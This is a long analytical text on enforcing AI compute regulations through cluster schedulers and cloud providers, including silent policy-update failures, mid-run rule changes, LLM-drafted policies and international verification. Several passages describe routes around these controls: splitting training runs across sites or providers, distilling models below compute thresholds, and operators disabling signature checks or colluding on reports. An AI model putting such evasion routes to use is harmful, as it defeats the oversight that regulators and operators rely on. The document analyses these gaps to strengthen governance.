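BIS filed the extension at 4:15 on a Thursday afternoon, and the suspension would have ended the following Monday. An operator who had programmed the check to switch on that Monday had one full working day to notice the change. The new end date, 10 January, is a Sunday. The notice uses "through" that date in its summary but "until" in its formal dates line, so a cautious operator would treat the rule as active that Sunday. The operator should also keep collecting ownership shares during the suspension, because finding out who owns every customer takes too long to leave until the final weekend.

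In the EU, an operator preparing a check for August 2026 could not be sure for eight months that anyone would need it. Many of the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, six days before the old deadline.

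The new dates are 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the amendment. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and European Parliament Research records the first harmonised standard only in October 2026. The amendment also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, a change that an operator who read only that the EU had "delayed the AI Act" would have missed. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

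A fixed threshold can also go out of date as training computation grows. Ansari notes that the EU's 10^25 figure is fixed, while the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, training computation grows tenfold in about 20 months, so the threshold covers more and more models. The Act allows for updates but contains no formula or schedule for them.

BIS (2026) announced the rule on remote access on Sunday 15 November 2026, and it took effect only four days later. It also introduced a unit that many operators' records may lack. The rule applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, gives customers covered by the rule access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed used in export law. An NVIDIA H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit corresponds to about 760 of them. The example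 job, on 512 H100s, would stay below the limit, but two such jobs at once would exceed it.

The rule also removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. For 18 months, an operator who coded the published regulations word for word would have applied requirements that BIS had announced in May 2025 it would not enforce.

Operators can prepare for such changes by keeping numbers, dates and lists in a data file that the policy reads. They can then move the affiliates date to January by editing one line, but a new unit such as TPP still needs new code.

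### Updates that fail silently

When the operator changes a rule, the change may never take effect. If the new policy is broken, Slurm and Kubernetes both continue with the last one that worked, so that a typing error does not stop every job. This is sensible, but it leaves the old rule in force.

Suppose the operator lowers the example rule's threshold from 256 accelerators to 128 but leaves out a bracket in the Slurm script. Slurm keeps using the previous version. It still refuses a 512-accelerator job without a plan, so the check appears to work, but it admits 200-accelerator jobs without one. When someone restarts Slurm's controller for an upgrade months later, it fails to start because an invalid script is fatal at startup. The person doing the upgrade may not know that a colleague edited the script.

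Kubernetes policy files on disk carry the same risk. The API server logs an error when it rejects an update, so the operator should set up an alert for that error.

For Slurm, the best place to catch errors is a test cluster. SchedMD's *Changes in 26.05.0rc1* lists a new detailed trace for job_submit scripts that fail while running, which operators get by turning on a debugging flag. SchedMD advises against using the debugging settings for script errors on production clusters. Neither a trace nor a syntax check would reveal a wrong number, such as 1,280 instead of 128.

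If one of three Kubernetes API servers still has the old policy files and each server receives a third of the requests, a job that the new rule forbids has a one in three chance of being accepted each time an engineer submits it. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − (2/3)^3, or about 70%. The engineer may not be trying to evade the rule, because people often resubmit a job after an error they don't understand.

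The Kubernetes project suggests distributing the policy files with ordinary configuration tools such as Ansible or Puppet. Policies loaded from these files have a reserved suffix in their names, so an auditor can tell from the log whether a refusal came from a file or from a policy stored in the cluster.

**Changed job fields.** SchedMD warns that the job fields available to a script change occasionally between versions, and refers operators to Slurm's source code for the current list. For example, `gres` is now only a legacy name for `tres_per_node`. The example Lua script reads the total GPU request with `job.tres_per_job or ""`, which supplies an empty string when the field has no value, so that the script also works for jobs without GPUs. If a future version renamed the field, the script would probably get the empty string every time, count zero GPUs and accept every job without reporting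 an error.

Plugins written in C have some protection, because an author can record the Slurm version that a plugin was built for. A different version of Slurm then gives an error when it tries to load the plugin. Without that record, the plugin may load anyway and cause failures that SchedMD calls difficult to diagnose.

SchedMD's *Release Notes for Slurm 25.11* marks an old version of Slurm's web interface for removal in version 26.05. If a program uses the old interface to read finished jobs and add up the computation for each model, its totals would stop rising after the upgrade. The threshold check would still run, but on outdated totals. To prevent this, the program should store the time of its last successful update beside each total, and the policy should hold large jobs if that time is more than, say, a day ago.

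**Run:ai's two sets of policies.** NVIDIA's Run:ai has a central control plane, where administrators write policies, and software on each cluster. It used to copy the policies to the clusters. NVIDIA ended this copying in version 2.23, to prevent conflicts with outdated policies on the clusters. What happens to the old copies depends on the version of the cluster software:

| Cluster version | Jobs submitted through Run:ai | Jobs submitted directly to the cluster | When an administrator edits a policy centrally |
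|---|---|---|---|
| 2.18 to 2.20 | The cluster's policies also apply | The cluster's policies apply | Run:ai removes the matching policy from the cluster, after an administrator acknowledges the change |
| 2.21 and later | Only the central policies apply | Any old policies left on the cluster apply | The old policies on the cluster stay as they were |

If the operator lowers the threshold from 256 to 128 accelerators on a newer cluster, a job on 200 accelerators needs a plan when the engineer submits it through Run:ai, but not when they submit it directly to Kubernetes, where the old copy of the policy still applies. A new cluster has no old copy, so Run:ai policies might not apply to direct submissions at all. This seriously qualifies NVIDIA's general statement that its policies apply however a job is submitted. NVIDIA tells administrators who want to enforce policies on the cluster itself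 to contact its support staff. An operator could also use an ordinary Kubernetes policy to refuse direct submissions.

The most reliable way to find all these faults is to submit a job that the new rule forbids but the old rule allowed, and see whether it is refused. If the threshold changes from 256 accelerators to 128, a test job on 192 accelerators without a plan shows which version is in force, because only the new one refuses it. A test job on 512 accelerators wouldn't show this, because both versions refuse it.

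Kubernetes offers a "dry run", in which a request goes through admission but the server does not store it, so the test job cannot start even if the policy fails to reject it. In Slurm, the operator can submit the job with a hold and then cancel it. The test should run at least daily, through every route users have for submitting jobs, and against each API server separately.

### A rule that changes on day four

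When rules change, operators must also decide what to do with jobs that started under the old ones. The example job has approval to run for ten days on 512 accelerators, and it saves a checkpoint every eight hours. At noon on day four, 84 hours into the run, a new rule takes effect that the job does not satisfy. By then the job has used 43,008 accelerator-hours. The last checkpoint was four hours ago, and the next is due in four hours.

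The operator can let the job finish, stop it at the next checkpoint or evict it at once. The table is based on an assumed restart time of half an hour, which uses 256 accelerator-hours.

| Choice | Time out of compliance | Accelerator-hours used in that time | Lost if the job can resume later | Lost if the company has to discard the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let it finish | 6.5 days | 79,872 | 0 | 122,880 |
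| Stop at the next checkpoint | 4 hours (0.17 days) | 2,048 | 256 | 45,056 |
| Evict at once | None, apart from shutdown | 0 | 2,304 | 43,008 |

If the company can fix the problem, for instance by getting a second signature on the plan, even immediate eviction wastes less than 2% of the job's total. The loss would be larger if checkpoints were further apart. On average, eviction at a random moment costs

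lost accelerator-hours = N × (T/2 + R),

where N is the number of accelerators, T the hours between checkpoints and R the hours a restart takes. With one checkpoint a day, the example job would lose 6,400 accelerator-hours on average.

Waiting for the next checkpoint saves 2,048 accelerator-hours but leaves the job out of compliance for four hours. That seems worthwhile for an internal paperwork rule, but if a rule bars a customer from using the chips at all, the operator probably should not allow another four hours. Some training programs can save a checkpoint on request, which makes the choice much easier. If saving takes ten minutes, the job is out of compliance for ten minutes and loses only the time needed to restart.

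Letting the job finish costs the least if the new rule allows it, and the most if the company then has to discard the model. Someone therefore has to check whether the rule covers work already under way before deciding. The US rule on remote access gives existing services 90 days, far longer than the 6.5 days the example job has left, but it gives certain shipments already in transit only 30 days. An operator's own rules should include a similar provision so that the staff on duty don't have to decide for themselves when a rule changes during a job.

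Admission applies only to new requests, so changing the admission policy does not carry out any of these decisions. In Kueue, the controller for an existing check can evict a running job by rejecting it. In Slurm, an administrator can shorten a running job's time limit so that the job ends just after its next checkpoint.

A new policy can also stop a job that the operator meant to leave alone. If a machine fails on day six, a policy that covers pods would apply the new rule to the replacement pod and reject it, stalling the whole job just as a webhook outage can. To avoid this, a check that can modify jobs and pods can label every job and its pods with the version of the rules that admitted the job. The new policy then exempts pods with an older label until a set date. Users must not be able to edit this label, or they could choose which rules apply to them.

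Operators also need to update the checks when rules are loosened. When the US removed its threshold, any job waiting for that report could have started immediately, but only if someone removed the hold. Engineers whose jobs the orchestrator refused under an old rule will not know that those jobs would now pass, so the operator should search the log for such refusals and tell them.

### Introducing a rule in stages

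A new rule usually affects jobs that its author did not think of. Operators can limit the damage by first recording which jobs would fail, then warning users, and finally refusing the jobs. Kubernetes bindings have a setting for each stage. A Slurm script can do the same, because Slurm shows the user the script's message whether or not the script accepts the job.

For the change from 256 to 128 accelerators, two weeks of recording and two weeks of warnings might be enough. The operator should set the dates in advance, as Google's experience suggests. These stages suit only rules that the operator controls. When a legal duty applies from Thursday, as the remote access rule did, the operator has no time for a month of recording and warnings, and may have to refuse or hold jobs from the first day and correct mistakes by hand.

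Past jobs can replace some of that waiting. If the operator has stored old job requests, software can run both versions of the policy on all of them in minutes and list the jobs on which they disagree. For the example change, a year's records might give these invented figures:

| Accelerators requested | Jobs in the past year | Needed a plan under the old rule | Needs a plan under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
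| 128 or fewer | 19,450 | No | No |
| 129 to 256 | 400 | No | Yes |
| More than 256 | 150 | Yes | Yes |

The operator expects the two versions to disagree on the 400 jobs in the middle row and on no others. If they also disagree on a job with 64 accelerators, the new code has a fault. The list of disagreements also helps the operator estimate how much work the change would create. If each plan takes half an hour of a manager's time, the change would require 200 hours a year. If 250 of the 400 jobs are the same test, run on most working nights, a single plan for that test would remove most of the work.

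A replay, like an audit, needs the register of plans as it stood at the time, because jobs whose plans have since expired would otherwise appear to fail. A replay also can't show how people will react to a limit, such as some teams asking for exactly 128 once that is the maximum.

*Taming the Wild West of Research Computing* describes how IBM Research brought this kind of control to shared clusters for AI and scientific work. The administrators had faced competition for GPUs, many support requests and manual work even for simple tasks. They combined Kyverno for policies with Kueue for sharing GPUs and Argo CD for installing both. In the podcast interview *How Policies Saved us a Thousand Headaches* (KubeFM, 2025), Alessandro Pomponio of IBM Research discusses policies that stop one user from taking over the GPUs, block interactive use of pods and add placement rules to jobs automatically.

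Argo CD compares the cluster with a Git repository, a store of files that keeps every past version, and reports or reverses any difference. This approach, called GitOps, addresses several of the silent failures. Git records the author and date of every rule change, a colleague can review the change before it takes effect, and Argo CD detects when someone edits a policy directly on the cluster. But the comparison covers only what is in the repository, so it would miss a Slurm script that an administrator edits by hand.

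Pomponio also talks about training administrators, getting support from the people in charge and telling researchers about policy changes. IBM's rules are mostly about sharing machines fairly, but legal rules need to be explained too, because an engineer who sees only "refused" is likely to try again or look for another way to run the job.

### Policies drafted by language models

A language model can turn a paragraph of law into Rego or CEL within seconds, which helps when a rule takes effect four days after its announcement. But the draft can be valid code and still enforce the wrong rule. It may test for "256 or more" when the legal threshold is "more than 256", or let a job through when a value is missing, as a carelessly written Rego policy does.

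The source text can be wrong as well. BIS's notice on the affiliates rule gives the publication date as 30 September 2025 in its formal dates line and 20 September in its background section. Ansari says Executive Order 14179 revoked the US threshold, but according to the official record, Order 14148 did. European Parliament Research says Parliament and the Council adopted the EU amendment on 29 May 2026, but the regulation records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. A model or a person working from one of these documents could copy the mistake. Each date and number in a draft should therefore come with the passage it is based on, so that a reviewer can compare it with the official text.

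Replaying past jobs tests a draft well if the sample contains the right jobs. Suppose a reviewer works out the correct answers for n randomly chosen jobs, and the draft gets them all right. A draft with a true error rate of e would do this with probability (1 − e)^n. Setting that probability to 5% gives e ≈ 3/n, so getting all 300 of 300 jobs right suggests, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 1%.

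That result would mean little for the example change. Only 550 of the 20,000 past jobs used more than 128 accelerators, so a random sample of 300 would contain about eight of them. A draft that lets every job through could get more than 97% of the answers right. The reviewer should draw most of the sample from jobs near or above the threshold and add invented ones, such as a job with exactly 128 accelerators, one with no time limit and one that requests its GPUs in an unusual field.

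Another method is to have two models write the policy separately and run both drafts on the same jobs. A person then reads only the cases where the drafts disagree. If both models misread the law in the same way, the comparison will not show it. Similarly, an automated proof can establish that a draft in Cedar never admits a large job without a plan, but someone still has to decide whether the law requires this.

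Whichever method the operator uses, the model should not be able to put its own draft into force. A named person should approve the draft and remain responsible for it.

### Owners and exceptions

Every rule needs such a person, because most of the failures above begin with a change that nobody was assigned to notice. A short record beside each rule can hold what the owner needs. For the affiliates rule it might look like this:

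| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | BIS interim final rule of 30 September 2025 |
| Current status | Not in force, owing to a suspension |
| Next date | 10 January 2027 |
| Owner and deputy | Two named people in export compliance |
| Last checked against the official text | 4 December 2026 |
| If nobody confirms the status by the next date | Hold new jobs from affected customers |

The last line makes the check fail closed when people forget it. The rule needs a deputy because owners go on holiday and change jobs, and its next date is a Sunday soon after New Year. Since BIS filed the previous extension only four days before the deadline, the owner should check the official text every working day in the final week. Software can send the reminders and refuse to load any rule whose owner has left the company.

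Exceptions also go out of date. A team may have a good reason to run one large job without a plan, for example to test new machines before a deadline. If the operator exempts the team's namespace and nobody removes the exemption, the team can run large jobs without plans for years. It is safer to give each exception an end date that the policy itself enforces. In the Gatekeeper version of the example rule, the test for a plan identifier could become:

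```rego
excepted if {
    some e in input.parameters.exceptions
    e.namespace == input.review.namespace
    latest_end := time.now_ns() + (job.spec.activeDeadlineSeconds * 1000000000)
    latest_end < time.parse_rfc3339_ns(e.expires)
}

violation contains {"msg": "Jobs above 256 accelerators need a plan identifier."} if {
    large
    not excepted
    object.get(job.metadata, ["labels", "example.com/plan-id"], "") == ""
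}
```

- `exceptions` is a list that the operator supplies, with a namespace and an end date for each entry.
- `latest_end` adds the job's time limit to the current time. Rego counts time in billionths of a second, hence the multiplication.
- The exception applies only if the job would end before the exception does. An exception with two days left therefore cannot admit a ten-day job.
- If an entry has no end date, or the job has no time limit, `excepted` has no value and the ordinary rule applies.

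The calculation assumes that the job starts immediately. If the job may wait in a queue for a week, the operator should repeat the test just before it starts.

Kubernetes' own CEL policies have no function for the current time, so they cannot check whether an exception has expired. A separate program has to delete expired entries from the list of exceptions, and if that program stops, expired exceptions stay in effect. When a check depends on the time, the same job can pass on Friday and fail on Monday, so the operator also has to store the time of each decision for audits and replays.

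The record of each exception should also include the reason for it, who approved it and how many times it has been renewed. A team that asks for the same exception a third time has probably found a fault in the rule, and the rule's owner should consider changing it for everyone.

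## Arguments for and against using schedulers to enforce AI rules

A well-written and up-to-date check may still fail to enforce a rule, because enforcement also depends on who runs the orchestrator and what a refused customer does next. The argument for enforcing AI rules this way has five premises:

1. Large AI work passes through an orchestrator.
2. Someone can state the rule in terms of information that the orchestrator has.
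3. That information is reliable.
4. Whoever runs the orchestrator will enforce the rule.
5. A customer whose job the orchestrator refuses cannot easily run it elsewhere.

If all five are true, refusing a job prevents the work. Some rules can work when fewer are true. For example, whether another cloud would accept the job doesn't matter to a company that only wants its own engineers to get approval for large runs, but it matters a great deal to a government that wants to stop anyone from training a certain kind of model.

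### Cloud providers as intermediaries

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that cloud providers should stand between regulators and AI developers, much as banks do in the fight against money laundering. They describe four roles:

- **Securer:** protecting model weights and data from theft.
- **Record keeper:** storing information about customers and how much computation they use.
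- **Verifier:** checking that a customer's identity and activities match what the customer has reported.
- **Enforcer:** limiting or cutting off a customer who breaks the rules.

A check in the scheduler falls mostly under the enforcer role. In one proposal, which closely resembles the example rule, a cloud provider would withhold the machines for a training run above a threshold until the developer proved that it had notified the government or obtained approval.

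Cloud providers suit these roles because a few large ones each serve many developers, and they can target the heaviest users without affecting anyone else. In 2024, Heim and colleagues rated keeping records and suspending accounts as highly feasible, but considered it impossible to block a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. They presented their proposals as a concept for debate and said parts needed more work.

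Their case study was the US executive order on AI, which has since been revoked. US export controls now give cloud providers some of the same roles for a different purpose. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made case-by-case approval possible for exports of NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the buyer must vet its own customers and keep barred parties from using the chips remotely. A data centre that rents out these chips therefore has to act as verifier and enforcer.

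The November 2026 rule on remote access went further by requiring licences for data centres that serve certain foreign customers on a large scale.

All these measures concern who the customer is. Heim and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the risks from the most capable models, including those that domestic companies train, and the export rules do little about those risks.

### Whether large AI work passes through an orchestrator

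Large jobs nearly always go through an orchestrator at present, because starting and restarting a program by hand on hundreds of machines is impractical. But dangerous work may not always require a large job at any one site. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one such run, the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. If a company split the 512-accelerator example job equally among four sites, each part would go through an orchestrator, but would use only 128 accelerators, which is below the threshold of 256.

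Mueller, the most sceptical critic Ansari cites, argues that AI computation is just distributed computing, so governing it would unrealistically require controlling all distributed computing. Supporters can answer that nobody yet knows whether models trained over slow connections can keep up with the leading ones. An operator can also lower the threshold, but would then have to review many more harmless jobs.

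The premise therefore seems sound for the largest training runs but weaker for small ones. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training, so a developer could adapt an existing model for a harmful purpose on a few of its own machines.

### Whether the orchestrator has the right information

An orchestrator has access to accelerator counts, time limits and account names, but the public mostly worries about what a model can do. Ansari quotes Hooker's view that the relationship between computation and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". A developer could train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use it to produce a smaller model that stays below a compute threshold but has similar abilities. The developer could also enlarge a model after the initial training. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International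 Agreements on AI* that proving a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train does not show that the limit addresses the danger.

Supporters can reply that a threshold only needs to identify jobs that deserve a closer look. The example rule ensures that a person reads the plan for a job on 257 accelerators, without implying that the job is dangerous. This argument supports holding jobs for review but gives little support for refusing them automatically. It also doesn't address small but dangerous jobs, because no one would review them.

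### Whether the evidence is reliable

Engineers can mislabel jobs, and even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when undeclared training is rare. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator. But their interviews with six cloud providers suggested that much of the necessary technical data already exists because companies collect it to improve their services.

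How good the evidence has to be depends on who might falsify it. Ansari distinguishes commercial companies, well-funded non-state groups, and states. To deter a company, a check only has to make evasion more expensive than compliance. If disguising the example job halved its speed, the job would use 245,760 accelerator-hours instead of 122,880. Few companies would double a job's compute to avoid a four-hour plan review, but some might do so to avoid an outright ban. A state seeking a military advantage might accept a much larger increase. For states, Ansari recommends hardware on which tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later, since no hardware is likely to resist a state completely.

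### A cloud provider checking a customer, and a developer checking itself

The assumption that the operator will enforce the rule is much easier to defend for a cloud provider than for a developer with its own cluster.

| | Cloud provider checks a customer | Developer checks itself |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants the job to run | The customer, and the cloud provider's sales staff | The company that runs the check |
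| Who can change the rule | The cloud provider | The same company |
| Who keeps the log | The cloud provider | The same company |
| What a deliberate violation requires | Deceiving or persuading another company | An internal decision |

A cloud provider also has a reason to be lenient, because it earns money from the jobs it admits. But a regulator can fine it, and it may have many other customers to protect.

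A developer's own check still helps against mistakes and against one employee acting alone, but it offers little protection if management wants the job to run. Suppose a company needs a model before a rival's launch and the plan review would take a week. An executive could have the threshold raised from 256 accelerators to 600 for one afternoon. Keeping the policy in files that no one can delete through Kubernetes would not prevent this, because the company's staff can write to the disk.

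The separation between customer and cloud provider may be weakest for the largest training runs. Heim and colleagues point out that Google builds data centres for its own models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have had close financial ties to the cloud companies that serve them. Both partners in such arrangements gain from fast progress, so they have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. Heim and colleagues suggest outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers, licences for cloud providers and limits on the closest partnerships.

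### Taking the rule out of the developer's control

Several proposals would make it harder for a developer to change or ignore its own rule. Ansari's taxonomy rates the feasibility of 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale:

- "Currently deployable" means that a working prototype or production system exists.
- "Near-term" means that the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research.
- "Requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype.
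- "Speculative" means that it is only a concept.

The ratings are one author's judgement of the published literature. The table matches each proposal to the closest mechanism in the taxonomy.

| Safeguard | Closest mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud provider refuses the job | Cloud provider access control | Currently deployable |
| Outsiders audit the decision logs | Physical inspection and on-site auditing | Currently deployable |
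| The cluster accepts only a policy that an outsider has signed | Attestation of the job by hardware | Requires R&D |
| Several parties must approve a run before it starts | Multiparty cryptographic control | Speculative |
| Chips stop working without a licence | Hardware off-switches | Requires R&D |

Ansari also considers access control a strong fit for industry self-regulation. A company can adopt it without a new law or new hardware, but the rating does not mean that the control would bind a company that later decided to stop using it.

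An outside auditor could compare the decision log with the policy in force at the time and find, for example, that the threshold was 600 for one afternoon. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes auditing cloud providers by adding up each customer's computation from allocation logs, billing records and usage data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators also inspect system configurations, which could include the admission policies.

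These audits depend on complete records. Auditors can compare the log with a cloud customer's bills, but a developer that uses its own cluster may have no bills. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that an outside verifier record a hash and the time of all traffic into and out of the data centre. The developer must later show that its declared jobs account for that traffic, so deleting a job from the log would leave some traffic unexplained. The method does not show whether the declared jobs were allowed, and it does not cover machines that the developer keeps elsewhere. Audits also come too late to stop a ten-day job unless they run continuously.

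A regulator could sign the policy file, and the orchestrator could refuse to load any file without a valid signature. But a developer that runs the orchestrator can install a version that skips the signature check. Attestation could reveal the altered version to the regulator. The regulator could not stop the job by withholding a key, because the developer already holds its own weights and data. Instead, the regulator would have to require regular attestation reports and treat a missing report as a violation.

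**Approval by several parties.** An operator could easily write a Kueue check that waits for three people to approve a plan, but the company could just as easily remove it. In the version that Ansari rates as speculative, a training run cannot start until several independent parties, possibly including governments, have signed the request with their own cryptographic keys. Nobody has built a prototype. The designers would have to decide who chooses the signatories, how the signatories protect their keys, and what happens when one does not respond.

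Requiring more signatures makes delays more likely. Suppose each of five signatories independently has a 95% chance of answering before the deadline. Then 77% of acceptable jobs start on time if all five must approve, and 99.9% do if any three are enough, but three signatories can then overrule the other two. The accelerators must also be unable to run jobs without the signatures, so this proposal depends on special hardware.

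In Petrie's design, as Ansari describes it, each chip contains thousands of small security blocks, each controlling a circuit that the chip needs. The blocks count down a usage allowance as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, they disable their circuits until they receive a new signed licence. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of the transistors in an NVIDIA H100.

In another scheme, a chip with an expired licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. The example job's 512 accelerators would then do the work of about five, and its ten-day run would take 1,000 days. Changing the admission policy would not get around the limit, because it is built into the chips. But the chips could not evaluate a training plan, so someone would have to grant each approved plan an allowance, such as the example job's ceiling of 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

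Ansari cites estimates that the hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. In the meantime, many older accelerators would still work without a licence. Licensing also faces a political obstacle, because whoever issues the licences could disable another country's data centres. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, is much more modest. It would require companies to track the location of advanced chips, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

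### Whether refused customers can go elsewhere

The same Reuters story in The Korea Times reports that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent NVIDIA-powered computing outside China because they feared Washington would restrict their remote access. Customers may therefore look for alternatives before anyone refuses them service.

The US has responded by extending its rules to more places. BIS describes the remote access rule as a way to stop companies from avoiding export restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain US-owned buyers. This approach can work only while data centres depend on chips that the US controls. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire by pushing the rival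 country to develop its own chips faster, while very loose ones let companies keep evading them.

Heim and colleagues propose an international "club" whose members could buy the most advanced chips only if they adopted common oversight rules. They compare it to the banking system, where access to US banks depends on meeting anti-money-laundering standards. They acknowledge that the club could harm the US chip industry, and that some countries might attract business by staying outside it.

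A customer can also split a run among several cloud providers to keep each part below the threshold. Heim and colleagues argue that this will be difficult for the next generation of models, because each generation usually needs about ten times as much computation as the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers, and few companies have enough machines. This argument works well for runs far above the threshold, but a run only slightly above it could be split between two providers.

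Refusing to serve a finished model is less effective than refusing to train one. Ansari's *Beyond Training* recounts Alexander's argument that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, make control through a few cloud providers partly obsolete. A user refused by one company can run such a model on any suitable machines.

### What verification of an international agreement would add

If governments agreed to limit AI training, each would worry that the others were cheating, perhaps with help from their own companies. Neither the United States nor China would be reassured by a log from the other's cloud providers. Baker and colleagues divide the verification problem into four questions, and a scheduler's log helps answer only some of them.

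| Question | What a scheduler's log contributes |
|---|---|
| Did the declared jobs run as described? | A list of jobs for inspectors to test |
| Do the declared models, data and code meet the rules? | Plan identifiers and test results, if the policy required them |
| Do the declared jobs account for all use of the known data centres? | A total to compare with independent measurements |
| Are there any hidden data centres? | Nothing |

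Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to get the missing evidence. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The human methods could begin soonest. States could probably get around the technical ones until researchers solve several open problems. The study covers the use of thousands of chips for months, so a job the size of the example would fall outside it.

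*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how inspectors could rule out a large training run. A data centre declares what its chips have done. Inspectors verify as much of this as they can, for example by rerunning parts of jobs on machines that both sides trust, and then calculate whether the unverified chip-hours would be enough for a violation.

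Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s and the inspectors verify 95% of their use over 90 days. That leaves 1.08 million accelerator-hours unverified, enough for at most 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so the data centre could not have secretly trained a model above 10^25 FLOP in that time. But three such data centres could have done it together. Scher and Thiergart identify this kind of distributed training as one of the main difficulties, and they think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

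They suggest making such cooperation harder by limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections and an external connection fast enough to send text to users but too slow for efficient training across groups. They also argue that governments could make up for immature technology by letting inspectors into data centres. Ansari likewise considers physical inspection ready for use, and rates access control by cloud providers as poorly suited to treaties.

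### Objections to checks that work

Some critics object to enforcement through cloud providers even if it would be effective.

Checking jobs before they run can expose a company's confidential information. A large job request shows when the company is starting a major run and how many accelerators it will use, and the attached plan may reveal much more. This information is especially sensitive if the cloud provider also develops competing models. Heim and colleagues reply that a cloud provider can estimate a job's type and size without seeing the customer's code, and could inform the government only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

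Foreign customers may still object to cloud providers seeing their plans, because governments can compel companies to share information. In 2022 the US government used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts, and a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services when asked. A regulator could partly address this concern by keeping the plans itself and telling the cloud provider only whether each one is approved. The provider would still know the size of the job.

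If the few largest cloud providers used the same list of barred customers, a company on the list might have nowhere to train a large model. That makes enforcement effective but also makes abuse more harmful. Researchers cited by Ansari warn that governments could misuse such controls and that established AI companies could shape the rules to keep out competitors. Heim and colleagues worry that the cost of compliance could strengthen the largest cloud providers, and suggest open-source tools to reduce that cost.

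Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any system that both verifies and enforces compliance, for example by requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. If all of them must agree before a cloud provider can stop a job, any one of them can keep it running, whereas requiring everyone's approval to start a training run lets any one party block it. Designers have to decide whether it is worse to block a job wrongly or to let one run that should be stopped.

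**Wrongful refusals.** A false alarm, an outdated list or confusion between two companies with similar names can stop a legitimate job. If the customer has reserved the machines for the example job, each day of delay wastes 12,288 accelerator-hours, and a small company might also miss a crucial deadline. Heim and colleagues want a process for appeals and correction. They also mention milder measures than cutting a customer off, such as slowing access until the approvals arrive.

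The speed of appeals can matter as much as the error rate. If a cloud provider wrongly stops 20 jobs of this size in a year and settles each appeal in a day, customers lose 245,760 accelerator-hours, equal to two complete jobs. If each appeal takes ten days, they lose the equivalent of 20 complete jobs. The provider should set a deadline for each appeal and decide in advance what happens to the job if it misses that deadline. It could release a job that only lacks paperwork and continue to hold one from a customer whom the law may bar.
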